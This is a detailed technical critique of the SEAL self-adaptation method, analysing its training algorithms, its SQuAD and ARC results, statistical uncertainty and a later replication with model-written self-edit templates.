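Noise in the scores is an obvious possible explanation. Repeating the same inner loop can give a different result, and a passage has only about five questions. If two lists are equally good and chance decides their scores, best-of-five filtering trains the model to imitate one of its own ordinary lists, which is usually a mild mistake. GRPO would also lower the probability of the lower-scoring list, even though it is just as good. Xiong and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of samples is less stable than imitating good ones when the reward is a coarse signal of quality. In their experiments, Reinforce did worse than RAFT++ on both models. Removing the prompts whose answers were all wrong helped Reinforce considerably, but GRPO already gets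 no gradient from such prompts.

Dividing by a small standard deviation would amplify this noise. Xiong and colleagues found that the division made little difference on math problems, but their setup was unlikely to reveal the problem. With four samples and rewards of −1 or 1, any group with mixed results has a standard deviation between 0.87 and 1, so dividing by it changes almost nothing. With five self-edits scored on 15 answers each, the standard deviation of a group with mixed results can range from about 0.03 to 0.49. The division could therefore matter a lot for SEAL's passages. It would not explain instability well on the puzzles, where the reward is also binary.

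The small number of samples alone is a less convincing cause. Xiong and colleagues ran GRPO with only four answers per prompt, although they used 1,024 prompts at a time. Chaudhry used eight prompts with eight answers each, fewer samples per update than SEAL collects in a round, and training still improved the model in all nine main GRPO runs. Small groups can evidently work when the reward is exact, but they may not when scores are noisy, because a mean over five noisy scores is itself unreliable.

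SEAL's reward also changes as the model changes, and both algorithms' gradient estimates omit the term that would account for this. A long GRPO run would take many more steps in the slightly wrong direction than SEAL's two rounds on the passages, which amount to about 20 optimizer steps. ReST-EM may therefore appear stable partly because its training was so short. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, where training ran for more rounds with a different model, accuracy with one of SEAL's own instructions fell steadily under filtered imitation, so the method isn't stable in every setting.

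Finally, the policy-gradient methods may have been poorly tuned. They have more parts to tune than filtered imitation, and small changes can matter. RAFT performed worse when Xiong and colleagues added the probability ratio without clipping. Tuning also takes much longer with SEAL's reward. Chaudhry's GRPO runs sampled 19,200 answers each. At SEAL's 30 to 45 seconds per evaluation, scoring that many self-edits one after another would take 160 to 240 hours.

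ReST-EM was a sensible choice for a first demonstration. It is simple, needs only a rough ordering of the self-edits, and never makes a good self-edit less likely because of an unlucky score. A policy gradient makes sense only if the score differences are large and reliable enough to learn from. It can then use the size of each difference and directly discourage harmful self-edits.

The two methods can also be combined. Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, first sample solutions to programming problems and drop the problems on which the rewards barely differ. They then run GRPO from the opening lines of the best solutions, so that the model writes new endings instead of copying the old ones. They report better results than with ordinary GRPO. A similar rule for SEAL could skip any passage whose five scores vary no more than the scores from repeated runs of the same self-edit. This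 would remove the groups in which dividing by the standard deviation does the most damage, but it would also waste the inner loops already run on them.

### Whether the reward or the algorithm makes the difference

Later work has trained data generators with GRPO. Thrush and colleagues give each training example its own reward, calculated from the example's effect on the target model. Kaya and Rui's generator also learns from per-example rewards. Policy-gradient algorithms can therefore work for generating training data.

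These successes make SEAL's reward a more plausible cause of its instability than GRPO itself. SEAL gives a whole list of statements one noisy score, whereas a reward for each statement would let the algorithm favor the useful ones. But the successes don't show that per-example rewards fixed the instability, because the systems differ from SEAL in other ways. For instance, Thrush and colleagues reset their target model, so they also avoid the moving reward.

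Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations with fairly little compute, because ReST-EM and GRPO can start from the same scored batch. They could take SEAL's 250 scored self-edits, update one copy of the model with ReST-EM and another with GRPO, and compare the self-edits that the two copies write. Repeating this with more questions per passage would show whether GRPO improves as the scores become more reliable. If GRPO remained unstable, the cause would more likely be its settings or the moving reward than noise in the scores.

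## Experiments on learning facts from a passage

Two rounds of filtered imitation changed how well SEAL's model prepared new passages for its own training. The evidence comes from SEAL's main experiment, on knowledge incorporation, which means training a passage's content into the weights so that the model can answer questions without seeing the passage. Zweiger and colleagues used the base version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

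### The test and its baselines

Each training round used 50 passages from SQuAD's training set. The model wrote five self-edits per passage, and each self-edit was used for three fine-tunes with different random seeds, so a round required 750 fine-tuned copies. Two rounds gave the model about 100 of its own self-edits to imitate.

The final test used 200 passages from SQuAD's evaluation set, with 974 questions. Passages within a set can share a topic, but the training and evaluation sets do not overlap. For each test passage, a fresh copy of the model trained on the passage and a newly written self-edit, then answered the questions without access to the passage. GPT-4.1's grading instructions allowed extra details if the answer fully conveyed the reference answer and did not contradict it.

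For comparison, the group tested the model with no update and copies trained on the passage alone, on the passage plus implications the model had written before any reinforcement learning, or on the passage plus implications GPT-4.1 had written from the same prompt. GPT-4.1 tends to open with filler such as "Sure, here is the list of implications:", so a script removed the first line when a numbered list followed it.

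| What the copy trained on | Accuracy without the passage (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no update) | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 |

The paper's introduction gives the headline result as a rise from 33.5 to 47.0 percent. Of that 13.5-point gain, 6.2 points came from adding implications to the training text, and the model could already write those implications without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added the other 7.3 points. VentureBeat's *Self improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* (2025) reports that one social-media post celebrated a "40% boost in factual recall." That figure is the 13.5-point gain as a share of the initial 33.5 percent.

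The score table has no error margins, but the scores and the number of questions give a rough estimate. A score near 47 percent on 974 questions has a standard error of √(0.47 × 0.53 / 974), or 1.6 points, which is about how much the score would typically vary with another set of questions of the same size. The difference between two such scores, treated as independent, has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 7.3-point gain from reinforcement learning is more than three times that. The real error may be somewhat larger, because one fine-tune affects all five or so questions about a passage, but it would have to be much larger to account for the gain.

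### The comparison with GPT-4.1

SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's data is much less certain. It is 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974, which is less than half the standard error of either score. Zweiger and colleagues describe SEAL as "notably outperforming" GPT-4.1's data, although they call the slightly larger gain of 0.8 points from training on the passage alone negligible.

Both methods were scored on the same questions, which makes the comparison a bit more precise than one between independent scores, but not enough to support the claim. With one run per passage, a net lead of seven questions would reach two standard errors only if the methods' results differed on about a dozen questions or fewer. Copies of the model trained on different texts almost certainly differ on far more.

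A reader who published notes on the later, expanded paper by Zweiger and colleagues writes that the reported results cover five sampled self-edits per passage, without selecting the best. Averaging over five would reduce the noise from individual runs, but it would not remove the variation from the choice of passages or show how much the result depends on the reinforcement learning run that produced the policy. The reader also found the win over GPT-4.1 unconvincing.

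The results support calling the 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4.1 tied, which is still a good result for a model that small. Before reinforcement learning, the small model's implications trailed GPT-4.1's by 6.6 points, and training closed that gap. But the small model learned from the results of 1,500 fine-tunes on the same kind of test, while GPT-4.1 had one short prompt and no feedback.

The evidence from larger updates is no stronger. For one model trained on 200 passages at once, the June 2025 version of the paper reports SEAL 4.4 points ahead of GPT-4.1's data, but SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a summary updated that October, reports GPT-4.1's data 1.2 points ahead.

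### Five self-edit templates

A self-edit template is the instruction that specifies what kind of training text the model should write. All the scores so far used one template, which asks for "a list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content". Zweiger and colleagues chose it because it was the most typical in earlier work, though they noted that other researchers had got better results with rewrites or question-answer pairs. They then repeated the experiment with four other templates.

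Two of these change only the requested length, to "a long list" or "a very long list" of implications. The "rewrite" template is an instruction to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, each on its own line. "Self-QA" is an instruction to rewrite the passage as questions and answers, and a script makes each question-answer pair a separate training document. Each template had its own two rounds of reinforcement learning.

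| Template | Before training (%) | After round 1 (%) | After round 2 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 | +7.3 |
| Implications, long | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 | +2.5 |
| Implications, very long | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 | +7.1 |
| Rewrite | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 | +6.2 |
| Self-QA | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 | +11.4 |

The untrained model scored 49.3 percent with the "long" template and 49.4 percent with "rewrite", both above the 47.0 percent that SEAL reached with the standard template after training. The difference of just over 2 points is about one standard error, which is too small to support the kind of conclusion the paper draws from a difference of 0.7 points. But adding the word "long" to the prompt evidently helped about as much as two rounds of reinforcement learning, without any training.

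With a better prompt, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model also beat the 46.3 percent scored with GPT-4.1's data. The June 2025 paper reports no score for GPT-4.1 with the "long" or "rewrite" template, so that score is weak evidence of how good GPT-4.1's training data could be. SEAL's best score, 55.6 percent, is 9.3 points higher, well outside the noise, but the two scores differ in the prompt as well as in the model that wrote the data.

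Reinforcement learning still helped when the prompt was already good. "Rewrite" rose by 6.2 points, or nearly three standard errors, and finished with the highest score, 55.6. That score is probably a little high because it is the best of five results on one set of test passages. Training also narrowed the spread of the templates' scores from 12.1 points to 8.6, because the weakest template, Self-QA, gained the most.

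Self-QA's weak start is odd, since its training documents look most like the test. Zweiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Core Francisco Park and colleagues in which prompting for question-answer pairs beat prompting for implications, but here the untrained model did slightly worse with pairs. This may be because training on a pair teaches the model little beyond the fact in that pair, so it helps only if the test covers the same fact. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to choose its questions better, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

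Reinforcement learning improved accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 points with four of the five templates, though the paper claims gains of this size "in all cases". With the "long" template, accuracy rose by 3.1 points in the first round and fell by 0.6 in the second. The total gain of 2.5 points is about one standard error, so the results do not establish that training helped with this template.

The results in the table are also mixed on whether two rounds are enough. The paper reports diminishing returns after the second round. For "rewrite" and both long-list templates, almost all of the gain came in the first round. Self-QA gained as much in the second round as in the first, so it may have improved further with more rounds. Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's two lead developers, told VentureBeat that he hoped more compute would improve the results further.

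### How much of the gain is length

Zweiger and colleagues show one passage's self-edits from successive rounds. The lists become more detailed and much longer. They suggest that the policy quickly settles on breaking a passage into easily learned atomic facts, or statements that each contain one piece of information. They add that the change is sometimes harder to see in other examples.

The training procedure gives the model an incentive to write self-contained lines, because each line of a list becomes a separate document. In a list about the Apollo passage, the line "He opposed it" would teach a copy of the model almost nothing, because nothing else in that document identifies "he" or "it". "Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, opposed the crewed program" makes sense on its own. A model rewarded for its scores after the update should learn to write more lines like this, though the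 paper reports no count that would confirm it.

A longer self-edit covers more of the passage, but it also trains the copy for more steps at the same high learning rate. With one document per step and ten epochs, a ten-line list plus the passage takes 110 steps, and a thirty-line list plus the passage takes 310. The comparison between templates doesn't separate these two effects. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the length of the list while keeping the number of steps fixed.

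More text is not always better. Before training, asking for a "very long" list scored 4.3 points lower than asking for a "long" one. The model may have repeated itself or made things up to lengthen the list. "Rewrite" did as well as the "long" template, probably with fewer documents. If the model wrote four versions of a passage, a copy would take only 50 steps, each on a longer text. Language models tend to recall a fact better after seeing it worded in several ways, and a set of full rewrites does this for every fact in the passage.

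For the standard template, length could account for the whole gain from reinforcement learning. Training added 7.3 points while the lists grew, and requesting longer lists added 9.6 points with no training. If the two worked through different mechanisms, doing both should have added close to 17 points. It added 12.1, which suggests that they overlap. Switching from implications to "rewrite" added 9.7 points without training and 15.9 with it, close to the 17.0 expected from summing the separate gains. These comparisons are differences between differences, with a standard error of about 3 points, so they are only weak evidence that reinforcement learning on the standard template mostly taught the model to write more.

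The long-list templates give a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from something other than length. The untrained model's best score from adjusting the length of its lists was 49.3 percent. After training, the two long-list templates peaked at 52.4 and 52.1 percent. Something other than length may therefore account for about 3 points, which is again not much more than one standard error. "Rewrite" and Self-QA gained more than this, but training could have lengthened those texts as well. The table lists only accuracies, and average lengths for each template and round would do much to settle how far length explains the gains.

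Zweiger and colleagues raise the length explanation themselves, and they tested it with the long-list templates. They conclude that longer self-edits help and that reinforcement learning adds a similar margin on top. That is right for "very long", which gained 7.1 points, but it overstates the gain for "long".

### What the expanded paper added

The expanded version of the paper, released after the June preprint, includes experiments on model size. Pari told VentureBeat that larger models are better at writing useful self-edits, but the article gives no scores. A larger model would probably write better lists even before reinforcement learning, so a higher final score would not by itself show that it benefits more from the training. A better measure of that benefit is how much each model's score improves over its score with the lists it wrote before training.

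In the five-template experiment, training helped with most of the templates. Each template had a separate training run, so the results don't show whether a policy trained to write implications would also write better rewrites. When asked whether SEAL generalizes to new styles of prompt, Pari said that it does, but these results support a narrower claim.

The expanded version also compares SEAL with *Generative Adapter* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which writes no training text. This method uses a trained network that takes in a new context, such as a passage, and outputs a low-rank adapter, the same kind of small added matrices that LoRA trains. Producing the adapter takes one forward pass, a single run of the network over its input, and no fine-tuning. According to the reader's notes, Generative Adapter beat SEAL on single passages.

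That result is unfavorable to SEAL, because its policy was trained on single passages. If the only aim is to get one page into the weights, writing study notes may be unnecessary. But people can read SEAL's notes, check them for errors, pool them across many passages, or use them to train a different model. SEAL also needs no second network, whereas the approach of Chen and colleagues requires training one first.

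### What SQuAD questions can measure

SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which Qwen2.5-7B had very probably been trained on. The model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly with no update. Some of the later gains may therefore come from strengthening facts it had already partly learned, which could be easier than teaching it new ones. Every method started from the same model, so this does not undermine the comparison between them. However, SEAL's 47.0 percent accuracy may be a poor predictor of how well it would work on a company's internal documents or recent news. Passages about invented people and events would be a better test because the model could not have seen those facts in training.

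SQuAD answers are also short spans of the passage, often names, dates or numbers. The updated model can answer every question correctly without drawing any inferences, even though the standard template asks for implications. The experiment therefore measures recall of stated facts and gives little reward for any benefit from inferences. The policy may also have learned what SQuAD's question writers tend to ask about. The test passages were new to it, but their questions came from the same dataset, so the scores can't distinguish a general skill at preparing text for training from familiarity with SQuAD.

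Some of the 7.3-point gain may also have come from the model getting better at learning from lists, rather than at writing them, because reinforcement learning updated the same weights that do both. This is plausible because the 100 imitated examples all contain encyclopedia passages followed by plain statements about them. Researchers could check by fine-tuning the original model on the trained model's lists, and the trained model on the original model's lists. If the original model gained the full 7.3 points from the new lists, the improvement would be due to better writing.

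## Experiments on choosing augmentations and training settings

In SEAL's second experiment, the model is given a puzzle and picks the settings for a short fine-tune on that puzzle. It writes no prose, so the results don't depend on the length and wording of training text, which complicate the passage results. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. The original version is now called ARC-AGI-1.

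### Turning one puzzle into many

An ARC puzzle consists of two to seven demonstrations, each pairing an input grid with an output grid, and one to three test inputs. A grid can have up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colors. The solver must produce every test output exactly and gets no partial credit. People find this fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), from the organization that runs the benchmark, reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles. A language model receives the grids as arrays of digits, which are less convenient to work with than the colored grids people see.

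A few demonstrations provide very little training data, so *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* uses a leave-one-out procedure to create more. Given four demonstrations, a script sets one aside and keeps the other three as examples, which makes a new puzzle with a known answer. Doing this for each demonstration gives four puzzles, and reordering the examples gives more. The augmentation functions then transform these puzzles to create additional ones. For instance, rotating every grid in a puzzle by 90 degrees produces a puzzle that looks different but has a closely related rule. Other functions shift the grids by up to four cells or double their resolution.

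In that paper's tests on 80 puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 29 with the full method but only 13 when trained without the augmentations. Changing which tokens counted in the loss made a much smaller difference. The full method still did well even though it used one configuration for every puzzle. With it, an 8-billion-parameter model that was first fine-tuned on synthetic ARC-style puzzles solved 53.0 percent of the public validation set.

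### The self-edit and the test

In SEAL, the prompt contains the puzzle's demonstrations, the list of options and an instruction to reply only with a JSON object, a standard text format for named values. Here is a self-edit in that format, with values made up for illustration:

    {
      "data_generation": {
        "use_basic_augmentations": true,
        "use_size_augmentations": true,
        "use_chain_augmentations": false,
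        "use_repeat_augmentations": false
      },
      "training": {
        "strategy": "train_using_output_tokens",
        "learning_rate": 0.0001,
        "num_train_epochs": 2
      }
    }

Zweiger and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with no special training on ARC. Because most ARC puzzles are too hard for this model even with test-time training, they picked 11 puzzles from ARC's training set and 8 from its evaluation set that it could solve under good settings. They then ran one round of ReST-EM, with 15 self-edits per training puzzle and the 375-step limit described earlier.

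That limit may have allowed no more than three epochs on puzzles with the most training examples. The earlier test-time training paper used at most 250 examples per puzzle, with two in each step. If SEAL's inner loop did the same, an epoch on a puzzle with 250 examples took 125 steps.

For the final test, the trained model wrote five self-edits for each of the eight evaluation puzzles, giving 40 attempts in total. Each self-edit set how a separate copy of the model was fine-tuned.

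| Method | Success rate (%) | Equivalent out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt, no update | 0 | 0 |
| Self-edits from the untrained model | 20 | 8 |
| Self-edits after reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 29 |
| Hand-made configuration | 100 | 40 |

The first and last rows involve no self-edits from the model, so they describe eight puzzles rather than 40 attempts. The table compares ways of configuring one very small model on puzzles selected for that model, so it doesn't show what current AI systems can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's flagship model scores 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the benchmark.

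### How much eight puzzles can show

If the 40 attempts were independent, the 72.5 percent success rate would have a standard error of about 7 points. But the five attempts on each puzzle use the same grids, so they can all succeed if many settings work for that puzzle, or all fail if few do. The trained model may also write nearly the same settings five times, in which case the extra attempts mostly repeat one experiment. If the five attempts almost always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain little more than eight independent observations, and the standard error would be close to 16 points.

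The improvement still looks real. If we treat the two sets of self-edits as separate samples of only eight observations each, the 52.5-point gain is about 2.5 standard errors, though that formula is crude for so few puzzles. One or two lucky puzzles also can't have produced the whole gain. Training added 21 successes, and no puzzle can add more than five, so at least five of the eight puzzles must have improved.

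The size of the gain is much less certain. A different eight test puzzles might have given a rise of 25 points or of 70. The result also comes from a single reinforcement learning run, which probably trained on few examples. If the untrained model succeeded as often on the 11 training puzzles as on the test puzzles, only about 33 of its 165 self-edits worked, and the step limit may have removed some of those. A second run could have started from a noticeably different set of examples.

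It is also unclear what the untrained model was doing wrong. Leaving all the augmentations off would probably hurt, given how much they mattered in the earlier paper, and so would a learning rate too low to change the copy's answer. A 1-billion-parameter model may also sometimes write invalid JSON, and the SEAL paper doesn't report how often this happened. Fixing any of these mistakes would raise the score. Learning to write valid JSON with the augmentations on would be useful, but it's a much smaller achievement than learning to train oneself on a new kind of problem.

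### One good configuration may be enough

A single configuration solves every puzzle in the test, so the experiment can't establish that the model looks at the grids and decides what kind of practice would help. That ability would fit the group's broader goal, which Jyothish Pari described to MIT News as giving language models people's ability to know how they learn best.

Zweiger and colleagues call the hand-made configuration an upper bound. It uses a learning rate of 0.0001, two epochs and two examples per step for every puzzle. We can learn little about the configuration from its perfect score, because the group had picked puzzles from the evaluation set that test-time training could solve. Still, a script that output these settings every time would beat the trained SEAL model by 27.5 points.

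The paper nearly makes this objection itself. It defends the small number of training puzzles by noting that the earlier work used the same configuration throughout, so "learning a fixed self-edit" doesn't require a large set. This is a fair defense of the sample size, but it also concedes that training was expected to find one good setting, although the paper elsewhere describes the experiment as a test of whether SEAL can configure adaptation autonomously.

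Filtered imitation could produce the whole improvement without the model learning to fit settings to puzzles. Suppose 20 percent of the untrained model's self-edits contain settings that work on every puzzle, and the rest never work. The model's success rate then starts at 20 percent. The filter keeps only the workable settings, and imitating them makes the model write them more often. The success rate can rise to 72.5 percent, or to 100, without the model using the grids to choose settings. If the same settings worked on all 11 training puzzles, training would not reward the model for using the grids.

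The model may still have learned to fit its choices to each puzzle to some extent, since it sees the demonstrations before it fills in the form. It couldn't solve any of the test puzzles from its prompt, so it probably didn't understand their rules in depth, but useful choices might depend only on a rough feature such as grid size. For example, doubling the resolution of a grid that already has 30 rows makes a very long training example. The 11 failures are equally hard to interpret. The model's choices may have suited those particular puzzles badly, or they may reflect habits of the untrained model that a single round of training didn't remove.

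A shuffled control would separate these possibilities. Researchers could apply the self-edits that the trained model wrote for each puzzle to the other seven, which would require 280 more fine-tunes. If about 72 percent still succeeded, that would mean the model had learned settings that work in general. If the success rate dropped, that would mean tailoring the settings to each puzzle had helped. Publishing the 40 self-edits would take even less work, and if nearly all of them contained the same values, the control would be unnecessary.

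A fixed-setting baseline would test whether reinforcement learning was needed. SEAL's one training round took 165 fine-tunes, enough to try 15 fixed configurations on all 11 training puzzles. The best configuration could then be applied unchanged to the eight test puzzles. If it matched or beat SEAL's 72.5 percent, the edit policy would add nothing on these puzzles. The hand-made configuration is an imperfect substitute for this baseline because it came from earlier research, not from a search using the same number of fine-tunes.

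Neither control could show that fitting settings to each puzzle improves on the best fixed choice, because that choice already scores 100 percent here. Showing that would take a set of puzzles that need different settings, so that no single configuration solves them all. ARC may not contain many such puzzles for a model this small. The best settings may depend more on the model than on the puzzle. The earlier paper found a learning rate of 0.00005 best for its 1-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 best for its 8-billion-parameter one. SEAL's hand-made configuration works with the larger rate on a 1-billion-parameter model. That model hadn't been fine-tuned on ARC-style puzzles beforehand, which might be why a higher rate suits it. If the best settings do depend mostly on the model, a developer could tune them once for each model.

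### Other systems that choose settings from results

SEAL's model has to choose its settings before it gets any score for the puzzle, whereas a tuning tool can adjust them after each result. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) introduces one such tool, LLMTuna, in which a language model receives an ordered history of earlier configurations and their scores and proposes the next configuration as JSON. The prompt can also include the training code and notes on how particular settings behave. Configurations are scored by validation bits per byte, a measure of how well the trained model predicts text it hasn't seen. LLMTuna adds the results of its search to the prompt, while SEAL updates the weights of the model that proposes the settings.

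Using a history of scores is a natural way to find one good configuration for a large training run. It would also give a stronger fixed-setting baseline for SEAL's puzzles, since each trial could build on the last. A trained policy makes more sense when new tasks keep arriving and each allows only one attempt, provided the tasks need different settings.

*Pioneer Agent* (2026) applies the trial-and-error approach to whole fine-tuning projects for small models. Its agent changes the training data and the number of epochs in response to scores on the target task, and mainly adjusts the epoch count when a run diverges or stops improving too early. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, the agent dropped a noisy outside data source and accuracy rose from 69.6 to 72.6 percent. On HumanEval, a programming test, training on solutions written by GPT-4.1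 gave 94.5 percent, compared with 96.9 percent for training on the model's own correct solutions. Few people would have guessed the second result from reading the data, which is a good reason to choose training data by its measured effect. But these improvements came from searching within a task, so they don't show that an agent has become better at choosing settings for the next one.

A closer relative of SEAL is *From Brute Force to Semantic Insight* (2026), in which a language model learns to design image augmentations. As in SEAL, training results are used to update the proposer's weights. Here, the language model is fine-tuned using the measured performance of an image-recognition network. The work also has much the same gap, because it assumes that the best augmentations depend on the network and the data but tests only one type of network, a ResNet, on one dataset. The paper acknowledges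 that it therefore can't measure whether the language model would adapt its designs to a different network or dataset.

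## A repeat with another model and model-written templates

In both of SEAL's experiments, people decided what form a self-edit would take by writing the template for the passages and the list of options for the puzzles. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a January 2026 study by Alistair Cheong and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can make that choice itself by having it write its own template and pick the training settings. The study also reruns two of SEAL's templates on a newer model, which makes it an independent check on the passage results.

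### The four conditions

Cheong and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons in text before it answers. They couldn't use SEAL's Qwen2.5-7B because earlier Qwen models often failed to produce usable templates. They kept SEAL's 50 training passages and 200 test passages, and ran each of four conditions for four rounds of filtered imitation.

Two conditions use SEAL's own templates: "implications", its standard one, and "rewrite", its strongest. In the third, the model is prompted to write a template before it sees any passage. It responds with six settings, including the LoRA rank, learning rate and number of epochs, and an instruction for producing training text. It then follows that instruction for each passage.

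The fourth condition adds an archive of past templates. The prompt also shows the two best and two worst templates so far, with their scores. Cheong and colleagues started the archive with four entries from SEAL's published results. The two best were "rewrite" and the "long list" version of implications, and the two worst were repeating the passage verbatim and an empty instruction.

Every condition had the same budget of 750 self-edits per round, or 15 per passage. In the two conditions with model-written templates, the 15 self-edits for each passage came from five templates, each filled in three times. For the test, the model wrote only one template and used it for all 200 passages, so each test score in those conditions depends heavily on which template the model happened to write.

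| Accuracy on test passages (%) | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Implications" | 20.3 | 26.3 | 23.9 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| "Rewrite" | 50.3 | 46.9 | 45.6 | 43.6 | 40.7 |
| Model-written, no archive | 26.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.1 | 28.7 |
| Model-written, with archive | 4.4 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 37.7 | 36.5 |

Most of these scores have a 95 percent interval of about 3 points either way. The intervals cover variation between passages but not between training runs, and the study reports only one run of each condition.

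### What the scores show

The "implications" row supports SEAL's central claim. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points over four rounds, which is more than three standard errors and almost the same as the 7.3 points that Zweiger and colleagues gained in two rounds. A second group, using a different model, therefore also improved accuracy with this template through reinforcement learning on self-edits.

The scores are much lower, though, and the study's tables don't include one for Qwen3-8B with no update. The older model used in SEAL answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly without an update. If Qwen3-8B would score about the same, training on its own lists of implications lowered its score, and four rounds of reinforcement learning recovered only part of the loss.

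The same doubt applies to the templates that the model wrote without an archive. Their scores rose by 2.4 points, about one standard error. Cheong and colleagues found that these templates converged on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. A typical one asks for strings such as "X is like a gear in a machine", which are poor preparation for a question about a name or a date. The prompt probably encouraged this, since it told the model to avoid relying on standard techniques and to prefer "high risk, high reward instructions", even though the best strategy in the study was plain rewriting, a very standard technique.

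The training settings may have mattered as much as the metaphors. By the fourth round, the test template without an archive used a learning rate of 0.0003, five epochs and eight training sequences per optimizer step. With 16 sequences, that makes 10 steps, whereas SEAL's settings give 160 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Such light training may have barely changed the model, which would also explain why the scores stayed flat.

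The archive condition did much better and peaked at 45.1 percent, well above "implications" but about 5 points below the untrained model's score with "rewrite", the best known template. This hardly counts as discovering a good strategy, because the prompt already contained "rewrite" and long implications as the examples to beat. The template the model favored combined the two, asking for paraphrases of the passage in several formats and then a list of its implications.

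### The archive condition's collapse and recovery

Before any training, the archive condition scored only 4.4 percent, which Cheong and colleagues attribute to the learning rate. Past a certain point, larger steps damage the model's existing abilities, including answering questions at all, and better training text can't make up for that damage.

Two of the first five training templates had a learning rate of 0.005, five times SEAL's. They scored badly enough to replace both of the archive's worst entries. The lower of those entries had scored 13.8 percent, so both new templates must have scored below that.

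The template behind the 4.4 percent used a learning rate of 0.0015, not far from SEAL's 0.001. It ran for 15 epochs but combined two sequences per step, so the copy took fewer steps than it would have with SEAL's settings. The template also included an instruction to write "hypothetical scenarios or alternative explanations", so much of the training text may have described things that aren't in the passage, and some of the wrong answers may have come from that text. The learning rate is still the most likely main cause, because 4.4 percent is far below what a working model of this size gets on these questions with no help.

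The archive then worked as intended. The next prompt included the two failures as examples to avoid, with their learning rates, and advised the model to stay close to the settings of the best templates. The next test template had a learning rate of 0.0005, and accuracy rose to 39.5 percent. The archive may not explain all of the improvement, because the model had also been fine-tuned on its first round of winners by then.

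After the second round, accuracy fell from 45.1 to 36.5 percent. Cheong and colleagues suggest that repeated training on an ever narrower family of self-edits degraded the model. A difference in settings may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the fall. The listed test templates from rounds 2 and 4 have the same wording and differ only in that each step combined two training sequences in round 2 and used one in round 4. The later copies therefore took about twice as many steps at the same high learning rate, which could have hurt them even if the model itself hadn't changed. Accuracy on the training passages also fell, from 40.1 to 36.3 percent, but the settings varied between rounds there too.

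### How the templates became alike

Cheong and colleagues measured variety by comparing the five templates that the model wrote in each training round. They used an embedding model to turn each instruction into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each of the ten pairs, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the results.

The similarity rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive, and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. The rescaling makes the change look small, because two texts with a cosine of zero score 0.5. On the original cosine scale, the similarity with the archive rose from about 0.61 to 0.96. By the last round with the archive, at least three of the five templates were identical, including their settings.

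Filtered imitation makes the templates more alike almost automatically. With two winners kept for each of 50 passages, a round yields up to 100 training examples for template writing, all from the same five templates. The prompt is also the same in every example, since the model writes its templates before seeing a passage. If one template is slightly better than the others and makes the top two on 45 passages, the model trains on it 45 times, and the next five templates will mostly be variations on it. A template that works very well on only three unusual passages appears three times in the training data and soon disappears.

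The archive made this worse because it stopped changing after the first round. None of the model's later templates scored high enough to replace the two best entries or low enough to replace the two worst, so every later prompt contained the same four examples.

The standard for entering the top two was also strange. The stored scores, 49.4 percent for "rewrite" and 49.3 for long implications, came from SEAL's older model, which had trained on the original passage as well as the self-edit. The new templates had to beat those scores without the passage. Rescoring would have changed little for "rewrite", which also reached about 50 percent with Qwen3-8B. Long implications might well have scored far lower, since the standard version scored only 20.3 percent, and a new template could then have replaced it. Cheong and colleagues recommend that future archives explicitly reward novelty. Rescoring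 the seed templates under the new conditions would be an even easier improvement.

They also suggest replacing filtered imitation with a reinforcement-learning method that shifts probabilities more gradually. A related system casts some doubt on how much that would help. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose which of its 28 layers an update should change, while a frozen SEAL model writes the training text. After one round of imitating the three best choices per passage, the model made only 14 different choices across 100 passages, and a single one accounted for 61 percent of the total. When they used other settings and kept only the best choice, the model made 59 or 67 different choices, so the loss of variety depends a lot on how hard the model trains on the best choices. Cheong and colleagues had kept two to get more variety,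 but keeping more evidently doesn't guarantee it.

Wang and colleagues preferred a method that learns from pairs of better and worse choices and stops widening the gap between them once it is large enough. The method preserved variety at first, but when they continued past the second round, the number of different choices fell from 82 to 5 by the fourth round in one version and from 85 to 33 in another. Accuracy rose slightly in both.

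A loss of variety therefore doesn't have to come with a loss of accuracy. In Cheong and colleagues' study, the templates written without an archive also became much more alike while accuracy held steady. But the model loses the chance to find something better later, which matters a great deal in a study that searches for new strategies and less in one that has already settled on a template.

### Why "rewrite" got worse

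The "rewrite" template produced the most troubling result. Zweiger and colleagues found that two rounds of training raised its score from 49.4 to 55.6 percent. In the repeat, its score fell in every round, from 50.3 to 40.7 percent. The 9.6-point drop is about four standard errors, so the choice of test passages is very unlikely to explain it. A loss of variety among templates can't explain it either, because the template never changed.

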